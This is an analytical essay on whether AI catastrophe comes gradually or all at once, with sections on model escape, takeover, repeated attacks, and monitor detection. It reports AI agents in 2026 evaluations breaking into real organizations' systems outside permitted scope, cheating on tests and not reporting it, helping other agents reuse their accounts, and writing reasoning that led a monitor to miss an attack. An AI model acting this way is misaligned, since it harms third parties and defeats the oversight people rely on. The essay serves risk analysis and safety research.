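In a 2023 essay, *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak illustrated the dispute over emergence with an athlete learning to jump over a 1-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases continuously with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height approaches 1 metre. The hurdle is a physical object, unlike an official's damage figure, and an athlete who jumps 95 centimetres hits it.

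Even a real hurdle does not guarantee a sudden change in the chance of success. Suppose the athlete's jumps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The average jump then has to improve by about 13 centimetres to raise the chance of clearing the hurdle from 10% to 90%. If the standard deviation is 20 centimetres, the average has to improve by about 51 centimetres. Each jump is still all-or-nothing, but the chance of success rises more gradually as the athlete improves.

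Barak accepts that many abrupt curves disappear under another metric, but denies that this makes all emergent abilities a mirage. He argues that many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require several steps to succeed together, like tossing several coins that must all land heads. He adds that before anyone has solved a complex task, people may not know how to divide it into simpler, predictable parts.

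His argument explains when a pass-or-fail score reflects the task itself rather than the grader's choice. A teacher can choose to give marks for a sum with one wrong digit, but someone whose plan requires ten steps doesn't benefit from completing nine. However, the argument depends on every step being indispensable. If each of ten steps works 80% of the time, the whole plan works 11% of the time. Adding a second, independent way to do each step, also with an 80% chance of working, raises that to 66%.

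### Four questions about each pathway

Chin compares six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional and whether one AI system or several cause it. None of the seven settles whether an outcome is all-or-nothing. Four other questions bear on that more directly:

- Does partial success do partial harm?
- Can people undo the result?
- Is the harm one event or a sum over many targets?
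- Does one missing step defeat the attempt?

| Pathway | Partial harm? | Can people undo it? | One event or a sum? | Does one missing step defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from a developer's control | Little before the escape | Often, if they find every copy | One event for each escape | Usually |
| Seizure of power | Yes, possibly severe | Not if it succeeds completely | Either | Yes, for a single plan |
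| Engineered pandemic | Little before release, a wide range after it | They can stop the spread but not reverse deaths | One release, then a sum over people infected | Yes, before release |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Yes | Mostly, by repair | A sum, unless failures cascade | At one site, not across all of them |
| Mass fraud or persuasion | Yes | In part | Usually a sum | No |
| Slow loss of control through delegation | Yes | Less and less as it proceeds | A sum over institutions | No |

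### Escape and seizure of power

A model has escaped if a copy of it is running on computers that its developer does not control. Copying half of a model's parameters does not produce a model that works half as well, and an attempt that gets past every barrier but the last leaves the model where it was. Escape is therefore close to all-or-nothing, though the harm that follows may vary in degree.

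Suppose the developer finds an escaped copy and shuts it down after a day. Stix and colleagues split the persistence of a disaster into how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more and how hard it is to interrupt the harm it has already started. Shutting down the copy solves only the first problem. The copy may have done no lasting damage if it spent the day looking for a computer to run on, but if it published stolen passwords or started another copy elsewhere, the harm can continue without it. Another threshold separates copies dying out from copies spreading, and it depends on how fast people remove them.

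Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They conclude that it "is not a binary state", because people can lose it at one level and keep it at a higher one, and one group can lose it while another keeps it. For example, a company may lose control of an escaped model while its government still controls the army and the power grid. But their definition covers everything people want, from food to friendship, so control under it was bound to come in degrees, and a particular loss of control may still be all-or-nothing.

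Seizing power can be all-or-nothing because a winner may be able to stop the losers from ever reversing the result. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the ability to kill or disempower all humans a decisive strategic advantage, and he describes four forms of it. A single AI agent might have it, or a group of agents might have it if they coordinated. In the other two forms, agents that did not coordinate might still disempower people if they all sought power, either within a short period or over a long one.

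The first two forms match the usual picture of takeover as one event. A takeover spread over a long period is more like a sum of separate events. In Carlsmith's example, one agent escapes and copies itself in one country, and another later does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people have more time to deal with the first before the second begins. Separate attempts can still turn into a single event, because a war or natural disaster could give many agents a reason to act at once, or one agent's open attempt could prompt others to join in.

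A takeover that fails could do great damage and kill millions of people. Stix and colleagues would call this bounded loss of control, meaning a disaster that is hard but possible to contain. Someone who counted only permanent takeovers would record it as zero. The expected harm from an attempt includes both outcomes:

expected harm = *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the chance that the takeover succeeds, *S* is the harm if it does, and *F* is the harm if it fails. Suppose *F* is 1% of *S*. When *p* is below about 1%, most of the expected harm comes from failures, but when *p* is 50%, successes account for 99% of it. Harm can therefore begin well before a takeover is likely to succeed, as premise 4 would suggest, but the early damage is a poor guide to how much worse a success would be.

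### Pandemics and the pathogen that is 90% complete

Chin models the risk of biological weapons as a simple chain, from a capable AI system to the release of a biological agent to mass injury and death. If any step before release is missing, the harm doesn't occur. After release, an outbreak either sustains itself or dies out. If it sustains itself, the number of deaths can vary enormously with the disease and how people respond. Premise 4 describes only this last stage well.

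An AI system that can design 90% of a pathogen may be much safer than one that can design all of it, depending on what the 90% measures. If it means nine of ten essential steps, the unfinished design may do no harm. If it means that the finished pathogen spreads 90% as well as intended, the pathogen could still cause a pandemic if it remains well above the threshold for sustained spread. Just below that threshold, it would cause an outbreak that fades.

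People can also finish work that an AI system leaves incomplete. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 people could design a dangerous pathogen unaided and 10,000 could do the last tenth of the work. A system that did the other nine-tenths would make the project feasible for 100 times as many people. The danger would then grow with each step the system learned, even though an unfinished pathogen would be harmless. A test that gave credit only for complete designs would not detect this increase.

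### Infrastructure, fraud and persuasion

Fraud fits premise 4 best. If a swindler's AI system contacts a million people and its success rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, the number of victims rises from 10,000 to 11,000. No single failure to stop a scam matters much, and banks can return some of the money. Persuasion usually works the same way, because changing a few more minds has a slightly larger effect.

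The exceptions occur where many small choices determine a single result. In an election, a few votes can decide who governs. People invented the rules for choosing a winner, but the threshold is real because officials act on it. Bank runs can happen without such a rule. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) recounts an example from classic sociology in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A slightly more convincing rumour might cause a few extra withdrawals, or it might start a run.

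The damage from attacks on infrastructure also adds up target by target if the targets are independent. An attacker who disables three water plants instead of two does about 50% more damage, and engineers can repair the plants. But Kasirzadeh notes that the failure of one power station can spread through a grid as the remaining stations become overloaded. In such a network, a small increase in an attacker's ability could turn a local power cut into a national one.

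Kasirzadeh applies the same reasoning to society as a whole. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, AI systems cause a series of smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, insecurity and mass unemployment, which gradually weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an abrupt, irreversible collapse. She supports the hypothesis with an imagined scenario set in 2040 and does not estimate where the critical threshold lies, so her argument shows how such a collapse could happen more than how likely it is.

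### Slow loss of control through delegation

People can also lose control without an attack or a collapse. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human oversight, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising oversight. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that passive loss alone could be an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden advance in AI.

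Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, competition will push institutions to hand it over, and institutions will then have less reason to serve human interests. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes and consent.

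At first the result might be relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities. Economic and political losses can reinforce each other, since companies can use economic power to change laws and public opinion. Some remedies would move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would become more dependent on the government, which would have less need of them.

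This pathway satisfies the wording of premise 4, because the harm grows gradually, but it gives little reassurance. People could lose the ability to reverse the harm while it is still small. For example, a country whose government had automated the police and army might still be prosperous and orderly, but its citizens could no longer force a change by protest or revolt. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of such tipping points as an open research question. Their conclusion doesn't depend on there being one, since people's influence could become harder to recover each year.

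Jedlička doubts that society would decline so smoothly. He says that Kulveit's team and Kasirzadeh consider only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out conflict, public resistance and changes in how people interpret AI, which could halt or reverse the process or cause abrupt social upheaval before advanced AI arrives. The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit's team, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and discuss checks and balances before arguing that these could fail. But neither side provides evidence on how strong resistance would be. Still, a slow technological change can provoke a fast political one, as Jedlička argues.

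### Many capabilities in one event

Treating a takeover as a single event may make it look sudden by hiding the many abilities it would require. An AI system might need to break into computers, obtain money, persuade people and avoid detection. Each of these abilities can improve gradually, and evaluators can test each separately. Human control also has several parts. Chin and colleagues list the ability to set and change goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to handle disturbances, and subsystems whose goals fit together.

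The usual reply is that gradual parts can still complete a whole abruptly. This is true, but requiring many parts does less to narrow the transition than Barak's coins suggest. Suppose that the chance of success at each skill follows the same S-shaped logistic curve as capability increases, and that the skills are independent and all essential:

| Essential skills | Success rate per skill when the whole works 10% of the time | Success rate per skill when the whole works 90% of the time | Transition width compared with one skill |
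|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 63% | 98% | 75% |
| 50 | 95.5% | 99.8% | 71% |

If a task requires 50 skills, a rise of about 4 percentage points in the success rate of each takes it from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. The change looks very abrupt when plotted against the success rate per skill. Plotted against capability, the transition is only 29% narrower than for one skill, because the last few points of reliability are hard to gain. Requiring more skills mainly delays success, and under these assumptions it can never narrow the transition by more than about 30%.

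The ability to complete a whole plan can appear much faster if one required skill lags behind the others and then improves quickly. Suppose a plan requires five skills, and an AI system already has four of them at 99% each. If a new tool raises the fifth from 5% to 90%, the system's chance of completing the plan rises from about 5% to 86%. An evaluator who had tested the skills separately would know beforehand that only one was weak, but one who had tested only complete plans would have seen about 19 failures in 20 attempts and might have concluded that the system was far from succeeding.

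## What many cheap attempts do to an all-or-nothing outcome

A plan that fails 19 times out of 20 is still dangerous if somebody can keep trying it. At a 5% chance per attempt, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. A single attempt either works or fails, but the success rate over thousands of attempts can rise gradually as competence does. Premise 4 can therefore hold for the number of successes, but it usually fails for the chance of getting at least one.

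### Successes, failures and the first success

Suppose that an AI system makes *n* independent attempts and that each succeeds with probability *p*. Three formulas describe what happens:

expected number of successes = *n* × *p*

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

average number of failures before the first success = (1 − *p*)/*p*

When each attempt has a small chance *p* of success, there are on average about 1/*p* failures before the first success. These failures matter because somebody may notice them. The right measure for fraud is the expected number of successes, since every success adds some harm, but where a single success cannot be undone, it is the chance of at least one.

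For a task of 50 steps in which any mistake is fatal, 1,000 attempts give these results:

| Reliability per step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success | Average failures before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% | 70,000 |
| 85% | 0.03% | 0.3 | 26% | 3,400 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 | 99% | 190 |
| 95% | 8% | 77 | Almost 100% | 12 |

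The expected number of successes rises steeply, by a factor of about 17 between 85% and 90% reliability, but it has no threshold. The chance of at least one success goes from 1% to 99% while a single attempt still almost always fails. An evaluator who ran 20 attempts at 90% reliability would see no successes about nine times out of ten.

A thousand attempts can be affordable. A typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy test network cost $168. If failed attacks cost the same, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000.

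### An earlier and narrower threshold

Repeated attempts make success likely at a lower level of competence. They can also make the transition from unlikely to likely success sharper. The next table gives the reliability per step needed for a 10% and a 90% chance of at least one success on the 50-step task. The last column gives the factor by which the loss per step (the negative logarithm of the reliability) must fall to raise the chance from 10% to 90%.

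| Attempts | Reliability for a 10% chance | Reliability for a 90% chance | Fall in loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 99.8% | 22-fold |
| 10 | 91.3% | 96.9% | 2.9-fold |
| 100 | 87.2% | 92.7% | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000 | 83.3% | 88.6% | 1.5-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 72.5% | 77.1% | 1.2-fold |

As with a single attempt, these factors do not depend on task length. With 1,000 attempts, the expected number of successes has to rise from about 0.1 to 2.3. Cutting the loss per step by a third is enough to produce that rise when success requires 50 correct steps in a row, because a small gain in the reliability of each step multiplies a tiny chance of success many times.

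Whether repeated attempts narrow the transition depends on how competence improves. Measured in percentage points of reliability, the transition is slightly wider with 1,000 attempts than with one. If every extra point took the same effort, repetition would let models reach the threshold earlier but wouldn't make the transition sharper. Under a scaling law, however, loss falls by a constant factor each time a model grows by a constant factor, and on that pattern the transition does get shorter.

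If errors fall with model size as fast as they did for GPT-3 on three-digit addition, the transition takes a 28-fold increase in size for a single attempt and a 1.6-fold increase for 1,000 attempts. If the largest models doubled in size every six months, the first transition would take more than two years and the second less than four months.

### Targets of differing difficulty

Experiments with repeated attempts have produced much more gradual curves than these. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each math or programming problem. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a collection of real software faults with one attempt at each, and 56% with the maximum of 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with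 one attempt at each, and 7.1% with 10,000.

These gains are large but far smaller than the formula for equally hard problems would give. With a 15.9% chance on every fault, DeepSeek's model would have fixed 97% of them given 20 attempts at each. With a 0.02% chance on every problem, Gemma-2B would have solved about 86% given 10,000 attempts at each.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the missing successes in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by looking at each problem separately. They used results on 128 math problems and on 159 prompts meant to make AI systems give harmful answers. For any one problem or prompt, each further attempt reduced the chance that every attempt would fail by a constant factor, as the formula predicts. The average over all of them improved much more slowly, because a few had such a small chance of success that thousands of attempts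 on them all failed.

With *k* attempts per item, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell roughly as *k*^(−*b*), a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this happens when the number of items with a success chance near *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) for very small *p*. Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports this explanation. Every harmful prompt worked on it within the allowed number of attempts, so no item was very hard for it, and the negative logarithm fell faster than any power law.

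A made-up example shows how much a mixture can flatten the curve. Suppose there are equal numbers of targets at which one attempt succeeds with a chance of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%:

| Attempts at each target | Chance of breaking a target at 1% per attempt | Average share of all targets broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 68% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 91% |

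The same smoothing occurs as competence improves. With 1,000 attempts, a 10-step attack has an even chance of succeeding at least once if each step works 48% of the time. A 500-step attack needs 98.6% reliability per step for the same chance. If the number of steps needed to attack a country's networks varied that much, the country would lose them over a long period as attackers improved.

However, this describes the share of targets that fall. If one success anywhere is enough for a catastrophe, it happens when the easiest target falls, and the harder ones give no protection. If an attacker needs one particular target, the chance of success follows that target's own steep curve. A forecaster who doesn't know how hard a target is may also reasonably predict a gradually rising probability that it falls, even though the actual transition is sudden.

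Repetition also has limits, because no practical number of attempts makes up for a missing skill. Brown and colleagues found that none of the eight Pythia models they tested solved any competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each problem. They suspected that the models' training text contained too little code.

More attempts also help little if someone can't tell which one worked. On a set of math problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. But when the researchers chose a final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4%. Hackers can usually tell whether an attempt worked, but someone who can carry out only one of 10,000 plans needs a reliable way to test them beforehand.

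### Harms that add up and attempts spread over time

When each success adds a little harm, the total harm from many attempts is predictable and grows gradually. If a million scam messages each have an independent 1% chance of working, the number of victims will usually be between about 9,800 and 10,200.

Spreading attempts over time can also make the danger rise gradually, but only if competence changes slowly. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 attempts a year at the 50-step task. If its reliability stays at 85% per step, the chance that it has succeeded at least once reaches 10% after about four months and 90% after nearly eight years. If its loss per step halves every year instead, the chance goes from 10% to 90% in about seven months, mostly because each attempt becomes more likely to succeed.

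### Attempts that succeed or fail together

The calculations so far assume that attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model are likely to succeed or fail together. The copies share their training and often their instructions and software, and they may all meet the same defence.

Suppose 1,000 attempts have an average success rate of 1%. If they are independent, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that a defence stops every attempt, and a 10% chance that it has a gap that lets each attempt succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success is only 10%, about the same as for ten independent attempts with a 1% success rate.

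A shared cause of failure therefore makes success less likely, but the chance of success rises more abruptly when that cause disappears. Once the gap exists, almost any attacker with 1,000 attempts will get through.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, a model broke into the systems of a real organization. Four of the six runs attacked the same company in the same test, which would be very unlikely if every run carried an equal and independent risk. All six came from exercises built by one outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

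Anthropic later found a seventh run, from the same partner's exercises, and built simulations that recreated parts of the situation. In one version, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of its runs, and two newer models in about 30%. The rate of one in 23,500 is therefore an average over many runs where the conditions for an attack were absent and a few where an attack was likely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly describes the incidents as a fault in the supply chain for evaluations rather than independent failures by different models.

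AISI's *Incident Report* covers a much smaller number of attempts. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, allowing internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, or 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. At that rate, 27 independent runs would give a 90% chance of at least one such action.

The runs differed from one another and were not independent. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 in 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol for the other in 35 runs, and the remaining five models for none. Some prompts contained an error that led agents to believe there was no permitted solution. One agent also left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents did so. This shared influence made misbehaviour more likely, because one attempt made the next one easier.

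The 8% is also the chance that an agent tried something it should not have, not the chance that it caused harm. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The risk per run is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt works, and the two can change separately. A rate measured on one model is also a poor guide to the next model's rate. In September 2026, AISI reported that in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, while Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5.

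### Forecasting failures too rare for a test to show

A company may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to people who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. They measured each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer will show a particular unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even when every answer in the test was harmless.

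If one person sends *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

When each attempt has its own probability of success, most of the risk often comes from the few worst queries, so Jones and colleagues used the ten highest probabilities in the test to estimate the highest probability in a larger set. They assumed that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 succeeds once in 10,000 tries and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. The power law then predicts a chance of about 1 in 180 for the worst query in 10,000, and 1 in 49 for the worst in 100,000.

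The researchers tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000. Their estimate for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. When they used 1,000 queries to predict the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000, the typical error was a factor of about 20. That is too rough to certify a model as safe, but it is more informative than a small test that finds no harmful answers.

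The elicitation probability works as a surrogate metric because it changes before the first visible failure. It extends premise 3 only from few queries to many on the same model, and does not predict what a more capable model will do. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful text, although a model could give the same information in many other words.

The method requires the test queries to resemble the ones that people later send. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ, and an attacker will look for queries that the test left out. An ordinary sample can also miss the important condition, as Anthropic's incidents show. Before those incidents, Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had signs of both simulation and reality and no permitted solution, so anyone forecasting from its earlier tests would have had no such cases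 to extrapolate from.

### When anyone sees the failed attempts

At 90% reliability per step, the first success on the 50-step task comes after an average of 190 failures. These would be a useful warning if people saw them. Suppose that people notice a fraction *d* of failures. The chance that the first success comes before anyone has noticed a failure is:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

| Reliability per step when attempts begin | No warning, if people notice 1 failure in 10 | No warning, if people notice 1 failure in 100 |
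|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 90% | 5% | 34% |
| 95% | 45% | 89% |
| 99% | 94% | 99% |

Warnings are likely if attempts begin while the system is still bad at the task, but unlikely if nobody tries until a new model or tool has made the system good at it, or if an agent waits until its chances are high. Early failures may also be hard to recognize. At 80% reliability per step, an attempt completes an average of only four of the 50 steps before its first mistake, and four steps of an attack may look much like the failed logins and scans that any network receives.

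The incidents of 2026 suggest that *d* can be low even for attempts that get much further. In its first review, Anthropic found break-ins dating back to April. It had started looking only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. A failed attack would normally leave less to find than these successful ones. The review also missed a break-in from January, which Anthropic found in August in transcripts that the review had left out. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

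AISI caught its incident sooner. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July a general security monitor flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Outside the institute, a maintainer of an open-source project had refused malicious code that an agent submitted. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

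In separate hacking tests, AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat and that models did not reliably report this when asked, so asking them is not a dependable substitute for watching them. The Decoder reports cheating rates for five models, ranging from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

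Automated monitors can do better, depending on what they examine. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the recorded incidents, those designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor treated this as true and recorded no real harm.

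## Contests between AI systems and human defenders

In the AISI incident, a maintainer who refused malicious code and a monitor that detected data leaving the network helped prevent harm. The same AI agents might have succeeded against less careful people. Many dangerous outcomes depend on how strong an AI system is compared with its opponents. The system's chance of winning may rise suddenly even if its abilities improve smoothly.

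### Two formulas for the chance of winning

A contest success function is a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the two sides' strengths. The economist Gordon Tullock used the best-known one in 1980 to study how groups compete for favours from governments. If the attacker has strength *a* and the defender has strength *d*, the attacker's chance of winning is:

*p* = *a*^*m* / (*a*^*m* + *d*^*m*)

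The exponent *m* sets how decisive a small advantage is. Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so *p* stays the same if both sides double their strength.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a formula that depends on the difference instead:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*k* × (*d* − *a*)))

Here *k* has the same role as *m*. The curve has the same shape as the one used for Elo ratings in chess, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64%, whether the two are beginners or masters.

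The two formulas give different results when both sides grow. Suppose an attacker of strength 60 faces a defender of strength 50, and then both strengths double. With *m* = 1, the ratio form gives the attacker a 55% chance of winning both before and after. With *k* = 0.04, the difference form gives 60% before and 69% after, so doubling both strengths helps the side that was already ahead.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited fights on an open battlefield with full information. He preferred the difference form where the losing side can hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted, because that form gives even a side that makes no effort some chance. But the choice is partly about units, since the two formulas are the same if strength in the difference form is the logarithm of strength in the ratio form, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya point out in *Contest Functions*.

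Hirshleifer also notes that *p* can be a share of the prize instead of the chance of winning all of it. If an attacker takes a share, harm is graded, although it may grow steeply. If the winner takes everything, harm is all-or-nothing and only its probability is graded.

### How decisive a small advantage is

In the ratio form, the attacker's odds of winning are (*a*/*d*)^*m*. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9 and a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, so the odds have to rise 81-fold to get from one to the other. Relative strength therefore has to rise by a factor of 81^(1/*m*):

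| Exponent *m* | Chance of winning for an attacker 20% stronger than the defender | Rise in relative strength that takes the chance from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 81-fold |
| 5 | 71% | 2.4-fold |
| 20 | 97% | 1.25-fold |

If *m* is 20, an attacker that improves from 10% weaker than the defender to 12% stronger goes from probably losing to probably winning. This abrupt change is in who controls the network or the territory, so it is not an artifact of a metric. Premise 4 of the argument for reassurance, that smoothly improving competence produces gradual harm, is therefore wrong for this contest, though it is roughly right when *m* = 1.

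Jia and colleagues interpret the exponent as a measure of noise. Suppose each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random amount of luck, and the better performance wins. With a suitable distribution of luck, this produces the ratio form exactly. When *m* is close to zero, the outcome depends almost entirely on luck and each side has about an even chance, while when *m* is very large, the stronger side almost always wins. Sudden changes in who wins are therefore most likely in contests where luck has little effect.

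The value of *m* also depends on how strength is measured, and a contest that is very sensitive to strength can be much less sensitive to model size. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system's strength were inversely proportional to its loss. Under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, strength would then grow in proportion to model size raised to the power 0.076. Even with *m* = 20, a developer would have to make the model 18 times as large to raise its chance of winning from 10% to 90% against a defender whose strength stayed the same.

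### Estimates from battles and wars

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated *m* from historical battles. The estimate was 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, with strength measured by the number of soldiers, and 3.42 for 188 observations from the Second World War, with strength measured by an index of combat power. To raise the chance of victory from 10% to 90%, relative strength has to rise about 500-fold at the first value and 3.6-fold at the second. The ratio form fitted the seventeenth-century battles better than the difference form.

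The two estimates measure strength differently, so the gap between them does not establish that modern war is more decisive. A count of soldiers leaves out their weapons, training and position. When these decide a battle, the result looks like luck if only the count is known, and the estimate of *m* comes out lower. Given its standard error, the wartime figure could also be anywhere from about 2.1 to 4.8, which corresponds to a transition anywhere from 8-fold to 2.5-fold.

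Estimates for whole wars are also low. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, found that countries that spent more on their armed forces were only slightly more likely to win. They attribute a 0.52% increase in the chance of victory to a 12% rise in spending in one passage and to a 1% rise in another. If about half the countries in their data won, the first version implies an *m* of about 0.1 and the second an *m* of about 1.

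These figures are rough, because the calculation uses a country's own spending but not its opponent's, and only about 30% of the conflicts had a clear winner. Jia and colleagues warn that all such estimates have another problem, because the two sides adjust their efforts according to how the contest is going.

Some theory supports a much higher exponent. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations in which each army loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. The army that starts slightly ahead loses fewer soldiers, so its lead grows until it wins. Hirshleifer treats this as the limiting case in which *m* is infinite. Hwang thinks this may be misleading, because the equations approximate a random process and work best when the armies are large and unevenly matched. When the armies are nearly equal, which is where *m* matters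 most, chance still affects the outcome.

None of the historical estimates comes close to 20, but they are of little use for hacking or an attempted escape, where there are no troops to count. AISI's tests on simulated networks don't provide an estimate of *m* for AI attacks either. In the Zero Energy test, for example, no security team was watching, so the result measures an attacker's performance against a fixed target. Researchers have also run games in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones and have fitted Elo-type curves to the results, but these games leave out most of what people could do in their defense. Estimating *m* for AI attacks would require many contests against live defenders, including a good number of close ones.

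### What defenders gain from AI

Defenders can use AI as well, to find flaws in their own software, for example, or to watch their networks. If their strength grows too, relative strength changes more slowly than the attacker's own abilities. Suppose an attacker's strength doubles every six months. The table gives the time its chance of winning takes to go from 10% to 90%:

| Defender's strength | *m* = 1 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 20 |
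|---|---|---|---|
| Does not grow | 3.2 years | 7.6 months | 1.9 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 6.3 years | 15 months | 3.8 months |
| Doubles every 8 months | 12.7 years | 2.5 years | 7.6 months |
| Doubles every 6 months | No change | No change | No change |

A defender who nearly keeps pace can stretch a transition from months to years. This is the strongest reason to expect gradual change even where *m* is high. But it depends on defenders adopting the tools, and an average can hide organizations that adopt nothing.

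The last row also relies on the ratio form, in which equal growth on both sides changes nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) dispute this in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, using simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws. In both, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. They suggest this could help people understand the effects of AI that scales up existing capabilities.

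In a made-up example, a program has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender search equally hard, and each has the same independent chance of finding any given flaw. Before the attack, the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed.

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
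| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The danger is greatest when both sides are moderately good at finding flaws, because unskilled attackers rarely find anything and highly skilled defenders have already repaired almost everything. Better tools for everyone could therefore bring on a dangerous period even if neither side ever gained a lead. The safer period afterwards also requires defenders to install repairs promptly and to write new software without adding flaws as fast as they remove them.

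An attacker may also need more or less strength than the defender for an even chance of winning. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance between offence and defence by comparing the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. In the ratio form, a defender's advantage multiplies *d* by a constant. If the constant is 3, the attacker needs three times the strength for an even chance. The whole curve moves to the right on a logarithmic axis, but raising the attacker's chance of winning from 10% to 90% still takes the same multiple of strength. Defenders who know that the balance favours them can therefore infer that the transition will come later, but not how abrupt it will be.

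Relying on AI can also make a defence fragile when the attacker is an AI system. For example, if defenders have a total strength of 100, of which 60 comes from AI systems, and an attacking AI has a strength of 40, the attacker has a 1% chance of winning with *m* = 5. Its chance rises to 50% if the defenders' AI systems stop working, and to 99% if they join the attack. AI systems that slow the transition while they support the defenders could therefore complete it in a day if they joined the attacker.

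### Contests on many fronts

An AI system that tried to take power would probably have to win more than one contest. Suppose there are nine independent fronts, the relative strength is the same on each, and *m* = 1. The width of the transition depends on how many fronts the attacker has to win:

| What the attacker must win | Relative strength for a 10% chance | Relative strength for a 90% chance | Rise |
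|---|---|---|---|
| A single front, the only one | 0.11 | 9 | 81-fold |
| At least one of nine | 0.012 | 0.29 | 25-fold |
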